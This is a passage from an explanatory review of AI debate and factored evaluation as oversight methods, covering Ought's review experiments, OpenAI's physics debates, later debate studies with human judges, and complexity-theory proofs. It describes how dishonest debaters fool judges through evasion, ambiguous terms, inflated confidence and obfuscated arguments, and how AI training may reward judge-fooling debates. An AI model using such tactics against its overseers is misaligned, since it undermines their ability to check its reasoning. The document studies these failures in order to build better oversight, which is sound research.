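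The experiments Ought reported in October 2019 used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The judge had to choose between two descriptions of the reviewer's opinion of the album, but could read at most 650 characters, or about 100 words. Two experts had read the whole review. One tried to answer honestly, while the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. Neither expert could lie about what the text contained or where a quotation came from, so quotations served the same purpose as the receipts in the accounts example.

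The judge could ask up to six sub-questions before deciding. The two experts gave competing answers to each, and a different judge chose between those answers in the same way. The process ended only where a judge was willing to choose without asking further questions.

The experiment tested whether judges could recognise honest answers, not whether the rules would make experts honest. Stuhlmüller explained that the malicious expert won by deceiving the judge, but the researchers relied on the honest expert to do the right thing.

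By October, more than 60 participants were working on the experiments, for over 150 hours a week in total. Ought had still not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for short reviews. Ought had meant to avoid enormous trees by having participants check answers, but these trees grew too. If a judge asks six questions and the judges of those questions each ask six more, there are 42 sub-questions, and a third level would add another 216. In the most extreme case, a tree with 42 sub-questions ran for over two months. Twenty-two participants worked on 195 assignments in it but never answered the original question.

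The researchers responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on one path through the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. This makes the game much more like the debates Irving and colleagues had proposed, in which the debaters follow a single line of argument. The game then also depends on their assumption that the experts will choose a path that exposes the flaw in the wrong answer.

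Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by trying to win, as players of other games do. Participants did find tactics, but many worked only under these particular rules or for album reviews. The researchers concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to spend concentrated time developing strategies. In one strategy under discussion, the judge always asks the experts how to decide between the two answers and then follows that procedure. In another, each expert must set out a complete argument in a standard format at the start. The final experiment took a similar approach.

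### Claim trees about film reviews

In January 2020, Ought reported on an experiment in which participants judged complete arguments one step at a time. An expert read a film review from the critic Roger Ebert's website and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert added quotations to rebut each step.

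Each tree came in three versions:

- At depth 0, participants saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotations. Some participants judged whether the quotations supported a sub-claim. Others judged whether the claim would be true if all the sub-claims were.

The participants did not read the review. Each gave a single step a probability from 0% to 100%, and at least four people judged every step. The verdict came entirely from these judgments, which is stricter than an ordinary debate, where one judge reads the whole exchange.

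The researchers combined the judgements of each step by taking a chosen percentile. For example, if four people give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical participants. The step passes if this percentile is above a chosen threshold, and the tree passes only if every step does. The researchers called this a "weakest-link" rule.

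The experts made 51 trees, and the analysis covers the 49 for which every step had enough judgements. Of these, 24 supported true claims and 25 supported false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgements in total. The researchers wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims, so at each depth they looked for the percentile and threshold that let them accept the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The table shows the results.

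| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 include the two trees that the researchers left out at depth 2.

The researchers chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, so these figures are weaker evidence of steady progress than they appear. The results at depth 0 show how much this choice can raise the apparent accuracy. Participants at that depth had no evidence about the review, and when they had to guess whether each claim was true, they were right on only 20 of the 51. With the chosen settings, the same participants appear to be right 55% of the time. Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time.

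The results also depended heavily on the settings. At depth 2, taking the median judgement with a threshold of 75% reduced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.55. The best settings at that depth used the 1st percentile, which is almost the lowest judgement anyone gave, so one very sceptical participant could reject a whole tree.

The experiment also did not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1. The method was right about 33 of 51 claims at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, and Ought did not establish a significant difference. Participants who judged a claim from its sub-claims could also see up to 600 characters of evidence, compared with 400 at depth 1. The comparison between depths is the most important one for factored cognition, because results at depth 1 show only that quotations help people judge a claim, while the hypothesis is that further splitting lets them judge claims they otherwise couldn't.

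The evidence that participants could recognise bad steps is somewhat better. The researchers looked at the weakest step in each depth-2 tree, using the 25th percentile of the judgements. This percentile fell below 25% in 9 of the trees for false claims and in 1 of those for true claims. If participants could not tell good steps from bad ones, a difference this large would occur in about one experiment in 100. But this result is also exploratory, and most of the false claims had no step that looked clearly weak.

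Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they read. The average probability they assigned was usually above 50% even for claims the experts knew to be false. Some true claims convinced almost everyone, but participants never rejected a false claim as consistently.

Ought warned that the results may not apply to other kinds of claims. Its employees wrote the claims and the trees, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims suited to trees of depth 2. The claims were also close to the text, because such small trees can't support long chains of inference. Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree. The researchers excluded judgements from people who said they had learned too much about the other steps, but this relied on the participants noticing.

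### Where the judges went wrong

To study the mistakes, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". The full review shows that the activists are immature adults in their twenties, one of whom has graduated from college. But the evidence is spread over the review, and the second expert could not find a short quotation that showed they were adults.

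The researchers described such cases with conditional probabilities. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim is probably true given only the quotation, but almost certainly false given the review as well. A participant who has seen only the quotation and accepts the claim is therefore reasoning correctly, and a more careful or more intelligent participant would do the same. They lack the necessary context because factored cognition limits what each participant sees.

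The rules made the problem worse, though. Rebuttals had to be quotations of at most 200 characters, while a review could have about 5,000. In a debate, the opponent could point out that the activists are adults and cite the college graduate as evidence. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals of this kind, with their own supporting quotations. This should work when the missing context is factual, but it is less clear that it would work for irony, where the opponent has to convince the judge that a sentence means the opposite of what it appears to mean, and the evidence is the tone of the whole review.

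The rule about quotations caused another problem when the evidence for a claim was missing. One expert falsely claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the reviewer emphasises the film's politics, describes the political reaction to it, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. None of these shows that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, though together they seem to support the claim. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The participants missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out, because no quotation from the review could show that the argument lacked something.

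Participants overlooked missing evidence for 8 of the 9 false claims they accepted. This is the same kind of error as in the argument about the melting ice cube, where true statements don't support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's rule that debaters can argue about the inference itself would let an opponent raise the objection, but the judge would still have to understand it.

True claims could fail because the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. One review describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who endures other people's rudeness until she snaps. An old racist bothers her at the nursing home where she works, a driver fills the air with black smoke, and a stranger in a bar gives away a plot twist in the book she is reading. No single sentence in the review's paragraph conveys much about whether the film is good, but someone who reads the whole paragraph will notice that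 it makes the film sound good.

Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, but whether they would depends on how the sentences work together. Suppose a judge starts at even odds that the reviewer likes the film, and each of six sentences multiplies those odds by 1.5. One sentence raises the probability from 50% to 60%. If the sentences contribute independently, all six raise the odds to 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. A tree could then reach the right answer by having a different person judge each sentence and multiplying the resulting odds.

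The weakest-link rule can't do this, because if each sentence has to show by itself that the reviewer likes the film, a sentence that makes this 60% likely fails any threshold above 60%. Even multiplication works only if the sentences contribute independently. The reader's sympathy for Ruth may build from one incident to the next, so a person who sees only the scene in the bar would miss most of the scene's effect.

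Some of the failures were less fundamental. The experts' mistakes in choosing claims or building trees contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 wrong rejections, and the researchers thought better quality control could prevent these mistakes.

### How small errors add up

Even good judges will often reject true claims if a tree has to pass at every step. Suppose that a tree has four steps, all of them valid, and that the judges get each one right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the tree passes is

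0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

The method would therefore reject about a third of true claims even if the arguments were sound. The trees at depth 2 averaged 4.2 steps, and the participants' wide disagreement suggests that many were right less than 90% of the time.

The rule is much better at stopping false claims. If one of the four steps is invalid, the tree passes only when the judges miss that step and also accept the other three. If they miss the invalid step 10% of the time and accept each valid step 90% of the time, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7%. This suited Ought's researchers, who were willing to reject some true claims in order to accept fewer false ones.

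But they also hoped to move on to trees of depth 5, which have many more steps. If every claim that isn't supported directly by quotations has three sub-claims, a tree of depth 2 has 4 steps and a tree of depth 5 has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. If judges are right about each step 90% of the time, a true claim at the top of the larger tree would pass about 3 times in a million. For it to pass 90% of the time, the judges could reject only about one valid step in 1,150.

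One remedy is to have several people vote on each step. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. A tree with four valid steps then passes about 97% of the time. Ought had already concluded from the music reviews that voting was necessary, because even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes. But voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. If the quotation about "rich kids" makes high-school students seem likely, it will seem that way to most judges, and adding more judges will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

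Debate avoids checking all 121 steps by following one path to a single disputed statement. If the opponent chose that statement without knowing anything about the judge, the judge would get it right 90% of the time. But this judge would get about 12 of the 121 valid steps wrong, and an opponent who can predict even one of these mistakes can lead the debate to it and defeat a true claim. How well debate works for large trees therefore depends partly on how predictable the judge's mistakes are, and Ought's experiments did not measure this.

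### The end of the series

Ought concluded that factored evaluation can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The researchers expected larger trees, more varied evidence and clearer instructions to improve the results. They wanted people with no knowledge of a field to eventually be able to spot-check complex arguments by its experts, and to judge claims about whole collections of books.

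Ought did not publish such experiments. In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller said he hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions. But Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began to build Elicit, initially a forecasting tool. The later posts on Ought's website are mostly about Elicit and include no further experiments of this kind.

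Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives cost as a reason for moving towards automation, because human work was too expensive for Ought's goal of making good reasoning widely available. The post still describes factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches" that developers will probably need if AI systems are to exceed human performance on such questions.

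In a question session in August 2022, Ought also explained why the early experiments had been hard to learn from. The researchers could have tested factored cognition on essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and choosing the right task was about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed to depend on the details of each task and seemed unlikely to hold in real use. Building a product gave the researchers specific tasks, and by then language models could do much of the work that had previously required human participants.

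## Debates with human judges and the arguments they could not resolve

While Ought's participants were judging arguments about album and film reviews, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI were testing debate itself, with people in all the roles. Ought's judges could have understood the reviews but did not have them to read, whereas OpenAI's judges had to settle physics questions that they lacked the skill to work out themselves.

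### Physics questions and a demanding target

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. A typical one is about a melting ice cube with an air bubble in it. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means the rules allowed. The team also tried questions about hidden texts but preferred physics, because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge.

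Barnes and colleagues first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them with two baselines: the workers' accuracy without help, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers tended to rush. But smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer either.

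The team therefore dropped the statistical comparison and aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and for everyone involved to feel that a dishonest debater is at a basic disadvantage. The researchers then repeatedly ran debates, looked for ways to cheat, and changed the rules to prevent them.

The experiments also needed judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. In the screening test that Barnes and Christiano describe, candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

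### How dishonest debaters escaped

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing short messages. Dishonest debaters avoided defeat by being evasive. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

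The researchers responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other's argument. The next round covers only one of the disputed objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The debate narrows in the same way as Alice and Bob's dispute over the accounts, but with arguments instead of sums.

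Someone has to choose which objection to pursue, but the judge doesn't know where the error is. If the rules let each debater choose half the time, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends. The solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they choose. As Barnes explained on AXRP, an honest debater who knows where the error is can accept several deductions, because winning makes up for them. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds an error.

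Debaters could also gain by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, the dishonest one says 99.99%, and the verdict goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case. The dishonest debater then wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome provides for one over the other. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03 bits. If it is false, the same debater loses log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6 bits. On average, exaggerating costs

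0.02 × 7.64 − 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.12 bits.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg" floats lower and displaces more water, which makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack. The honest debater had to explain the trick within 250 characters, which was difficult and often didn't work.

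Splitting an argument more finely can make this problem worse, because each piece loses the context that would have made its words clear.

Cross-examination relies on developers being able to copy an AI system. They save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy isn't told which step is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. The honest debater attacks the claim that the water spills over if the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, or the claim about displacement if it says the air is included. If the copy gives different answers when asked repeatedly, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

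Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers devised substitutes. In one version, each debater has a teammate who reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers the question. In another, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared and continue from there. This version requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely.

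Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. It forces a dishonest debater to commit to one complete argument at the start, so the honest debater can attack its flaw. But this works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer that contains an error which neither debater can locate efficiently. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number has factors, but finding the factors is extremely hard. Suppose Alice falsely claims that it has none, and Bob objects. A number with factors must have one that is no larger than its square root, so Alice has to rule out only those candidates. The debate could then go as follows:

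1. Alice divides the candidates into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. If both claims are true, the conclusion follows, so one of them must be false.
2. Bob knows this but doesn't know which one is false. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by repeating the process, and he can't.
3. Bob guesses. Alice has divided the candidates so that the factor is equally likely to be in either range, so half the time Bob picks the range without it. Everything Alice says from then on is true.
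4. Alice divides the chosen range in the same way, and Bob guesses again. After 20 rounds there are about a million possible ranges, and the chance that Bob has reached the one with the factor is about one in a million.
5. The debate ends at a single candidate. The judge tries dividing by it, finds that it is not a factor, and rules for Alice.

Nothing is wrong with the decomposition, since the judge can check every leaf by division and can see that the claims together imply the conclusion. The argument for debate fails at the step where Bob has to find a false claim and point to it.

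Bob can also make his own argument that a reliable test shows the number has factors. He can support this with a proof that the test works, so the true answer has a suitable claim tree too. But Alice can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a hidden error. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and any step in Alice's will almost certainly be correct.

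Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a simple test is much easier than finding a factor, so Alice's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. They were more worried about arguments that look just like honest ones.

Barnes ran into such an argument while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Without friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

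The researchers also gave a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose that Alice has to defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false and makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, so is *F*.

The claims *A* and "if *A*, then *F*" together imply *F*, which is false, so one of them must be false. The second is false if *A* is true, and the first is false otherwise, since formal logic counts "if *A*, then *F*" as true whenever *A* is false. Alice then supports each claim with two more, built in a similar way around a new uncertain statement. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ claims, so an opponent who has to guess finds the false one with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand after ten rounds.

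### The accounts, if nobody has done the sums

When Bob challenged a false total in the company's accounts, he knew which subtotal was wrong. Suppose instead that a bookkeeper has put one false entry among the 1,000 entries and included it in every subtotal above it. Both debaters know from the bank balance that the total is too high, but neither knows the correct subtotals. Alice copies the 4 divisional figures from the books, and they add up to the total. Bob has to guess which figure is wrong at every level, so he is no more likely to find the false entry than if he picked one of the 1,000 at random.

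The debate therefore almost always ends at a true entry, and the judge sees that it matches its receipt. The judge would see the same thing if the total were correct and a dishonest Bob insisted that there was an error somewhere. So the judge will accept false totals if they rule against challengers who can't find an error, and reject true ones if they rule for such challengers. The bank balance would settle the matter here, but many questions have no such shortcut, or none that the judge has reason to trust.

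Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which debaters can count exactly over short ranges but can only estimate over long ones. A dishonest debater who claims too high a count splits the excess evenly between the two halves of the range. The excess halves with every round, so by the time the debate reaches a range short enough to count, the claim about that range is probably correct.

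Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably expose a flaw. This can happen if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion about a set of accounts rests on 1,000 entries. If it would be wrong only if at least 100 entries were false, a judge who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding a false entry when the conclusion is wrong. If a single false entry is enough to make it wrong, the judge has to check 950 entries to have a 95% chance of finding it. Later protocols designed to prevent obfuscation also rely on robust arguments.

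The researchers believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. Their honest arguments about physics were already large. In two of them, about 30 questions covered less than half of the argument tree, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure at a leaf to favour the honest side.

Amplification has the same weakness. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the assistant can't answer. In the accounts example, a person asks the assistant for the 4 divisional subtotals, and the assistant gives the figures in the books because it can't work out the right ones. The figures add up, so the person reports the false total, and the assistant then trains on it. Someone who looks only at the top of the tree can't distinguish this case from one in which every answer is correct. Doing so may require examining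 the whole tree, which amplification is meant to avoid.

Evidence on how often people can construct such arguments is limited. Barnes and Christiano thought they could do it for every physics question they had been studying. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, and Barnes said on AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. In some subjects, an expert may find the argument suspicious. For example, someone who has solved many mechanics problems may notice that an argument about forces is much messier than one about energy would be, but it is difficult to convince a judge without that experience that this is suspicious.

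### Debates about hidden stories

Later studies with human judges mostly returned to reading comprehension, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers. Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw short quotations selected by writers who had read it, and a third group saw the quotations and an argument for each answer. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% with quotations, and adding arguments brought no further improvement (72%).

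The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Sixteen judges who had done well in a pilot had up to five minutes for each judgement. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments still made no significant difference when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain unless they were sure.

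*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result. Its judges could see none of the story except quotations that the software certified as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate but lost a few points for each extra round. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

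Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The model was much worse than people at finding useful evidence and at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer.

Debate worked better with stronger AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% with no help. Judges who read a finished debate were as accurate as those who could comment after each round and direct the debaters to a particular sub-problem.

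### What a hidden story can test

These results support one part of the case for debate, that an opponent brings out evidence the other side would prefer to hide. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In debates, the honest debater could quote that evidence. The most common problem in the debates that judges got wrong, present in 46% of them, was that the honest debater had not used the evidence well.

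The results provide much less evidence about decomposition. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read the story, and the judge could have understood it in less than an hour. As in Ought's experiments, the quotations were ready-made leaves of the argument tree. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Quoting a sentence rarely settles a dispute in physics or economics.

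The judges also read the whole debate, whereas in the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, a judge should be able to decide the outcome from a small part of an argument. Khan and colleagues noted this difference. A judge who reads 900 words about a story does not have to trust hundreds of unseen claims.

Obfuscated arguments are also unlikely to arise, because both debaters can search the story for passages that contradict the other side. Longer debates would not change this. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a member of the New York University group explained that debaters who keep quoting will eventually quote the whole story, and the judge can then read it and ignore the arguments. The speaker added that the group's method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. These are the questions for which debate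 needs factored cognition.

### Looking for a gap in skill

To make judges depend on the debaters' expertise, the same group helped create GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Scientists from other fields did poorly on the questions even after searching the internet for half an hour or more. The group hoped to hold debates about these questions, but the language models of the time were not good enough.

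*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's research plans, identifies this as the main difficulty in designing debate experiments. Researchers had either hidden information from the judge or used weaker language models as judges, but both methods may create a gap unlike the one between people and AI systems that reason better than people.

Two recent studies with human judges are mainly about whom debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate works when judges already have strong opinions, using judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, the human judges were right 70.1% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on an experiment designed so that judges could not already know the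 answers. Verdicts that judges gave with high confidence after a debate were also more reliable. Both studies report that debate helps human judges, but neither shows that a judge can follow an expert's argument down to steps that a layperson can check. The physics debates remain the most direct test of that with people, and they ended with a problem the researchers could not solve.

### How accurate should judges be?

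The studies also define success differently. Barnes et al. wanted trained judges to be right almost every time, while Michael et al. and Khan et al. looked for a significant improvement over consultancy.

One reason to demand near-perfect accuracy is that training rewards whatever wins. If judges are wrong in 16% of debates, an AI system may learn to produce more debates of that kind. The speaker from New York University found the 84% accuracy both reassuring and worrying, because the judges had practised for months and still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. A demanding target also takes few debates to test. If honest debaters won 90% of the time, they would lose four or more debates out of ten only about 1% of the time, so ten long and careful debates could be enough to show that a set of rules doesn't work. Michael and colleagues needed 250 sessions to show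 that a difference of ten percentage points was probably not due to chance. Studies of that size are easier to run with short, inexpensive debates, which leave little room for an obfuscated argument.

Measuring what debate contributed requires a baseline as well as the judges' accuracy, because judges who score 95% might have scored 93% after hearing from a single expert. A reasonable accuracy target also depends on the questions. Michael and colleagues estimated that even perfect judging would have reached only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the dataset. Debate could also improve on existing training methods long before it is reliable enough to trust by itself.

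Letting judges say they are unsure may reduce the conflict between these standards. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. This helps only if judges know when they are likely to be wrong. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. An obfuscated argument would be a harder test of judges' confidence, since every step they check is likely to be correct.

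## What mathematical proofs about debate assume and guarantee

The experiments with people did not show how to stop a debater whose argument contains an error that neither side can find. Researchers have also studied this problem mathematically, by describing debate as a game with exact rules and proving who wins under stated assumptions. A proof covers every possible strategy, including ones no experimenter has thought of, but it applies only to debates that satisfy its assumptions.

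### The judge, the oracle and the question

The proofs use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. A problem here is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as "Is this number prime?" The judge in these proofs is a fast algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which grows too quickly to count as polynomial, is about 10³⁰.

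The judge also represents a person, and nobody can write down human judgement as an algorithm. Researchers therefore model it as an oracle, a black box that answers a small yes-or-no question in a single step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the existing studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that lasted at least six weeks, and combine the results. Much of this is routine, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires the oracle.

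The debaters can consult the oracle too. A real person answers the judge's questions, but the AI system answers the debaters' questions by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Without help, the judge can answer questions in the class P, which a fast algorithm can solve. If an AI system proposes a solution for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in the class NP. For example, a seating plan that keeps feuding guests apart may be hard to find but is easy to check. Debate adds more layers of statement and reply. Alice now needs a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a second statement that leads the judge to accept her answer, whatever Bob says next.

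Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. An algorithm can try every line of play in turn while storing only the current one, but this would take an enormous amount of time. Two perfect debaters can settle the question by playing a single game, and the judge only has to check that they followed the rules and count the score.

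Debate can handle such long computations because the debaters can keep halving them, as in the debate about prime numbers. An algorithm with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, so it can take about that many steps before it starts to repeat itself. If Alice states what the memory contains at each midpoint, about 100 rounds are enough to reach a single disputed step.

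To choose the right half every time, Bob must know what the memory should contain, which may mean working through all 10³⁰ steps, and no real system could do that. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They wanted to show that, in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict what debate can teach an AI system.

A single AI system can achieve the same thing if the whole problem is mathematical. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast judge can verify the true answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking one untrusted system the right questions. But Shamir's method turns the computation into algebra, which requires its full definition, so it doesn't work when some steps consult a black box. Debate still works in that case because the judge can check the last disputed step by consulting the black box directly. Chen,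 Kalai and Xi describe this in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) as the reason researchers introduced a second debater.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 protocol replaces perfect debaters with ones that have realistic amounts of computing power. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including a prediction of each human answer it uses.
2. Bob either accepts the result or points to one step as wrong.
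3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

An honest debater wins with only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge asks no more questions about a billion steps than about a thousand. Every step is written out and small enough to check, so Bob can check them all, and obfuscated arguments are not a problem. In the company's accounts, Bob would compare all 1,000 entries with their receipts and add up every subtotal.

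People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle give different answers to the same question. Alice might predict that a person has a 75% chance of finding a flaw in a particular caffeine study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people and rules for Alice if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version requires that small shifts in human opinion have a limited effect on the final answer. Let *K* be a number such that shifting the probability of every human answer by at most δ shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *K*δ. The number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to *K*². In a computation of a million steps, *K* could be as large as about a million, because many tiny shifts in the same direction can add up. But the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below 1,000, the square root of the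 number of steps. The published protocol also has such large constants that, even if *K* is 1, the judge would collect more than eight million answers to settle one disputed step. A proof designed to keep this number small could presumably reduce it. The researchers checked a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

The protocol's main assumption is that Alice can write out a complete argument in steps that people can judge. An AI system's thinking may not break down into such steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about this research, answers this objection with the extended Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the AI system's thinking are both computations, the system's thinking can be rewritten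 in human-sized steps with at most a polynomial increase in length.

The post concedes that "polynomially longer" may still be far too long. If the system takes 10,000 steps and each corresponds to 10,000 human steps, the full argument has 100 million human steps. A language model may also answer quickly by using heuristics learned from its training data, and a justification that people could check might be as long as the data. Moreover, the reply shows only that people could check the computation. Someone who verified every multiplication in a neural network would know that the network had produced a particular piece of advice, but not whether the advice was good.

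Alice could instead write out the 10,000 large steps and expand only the one that Bob disputes, which takes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. But this allows obfuscated arguments again, because Bob may know that one of the large steps is wrong without knowing which.

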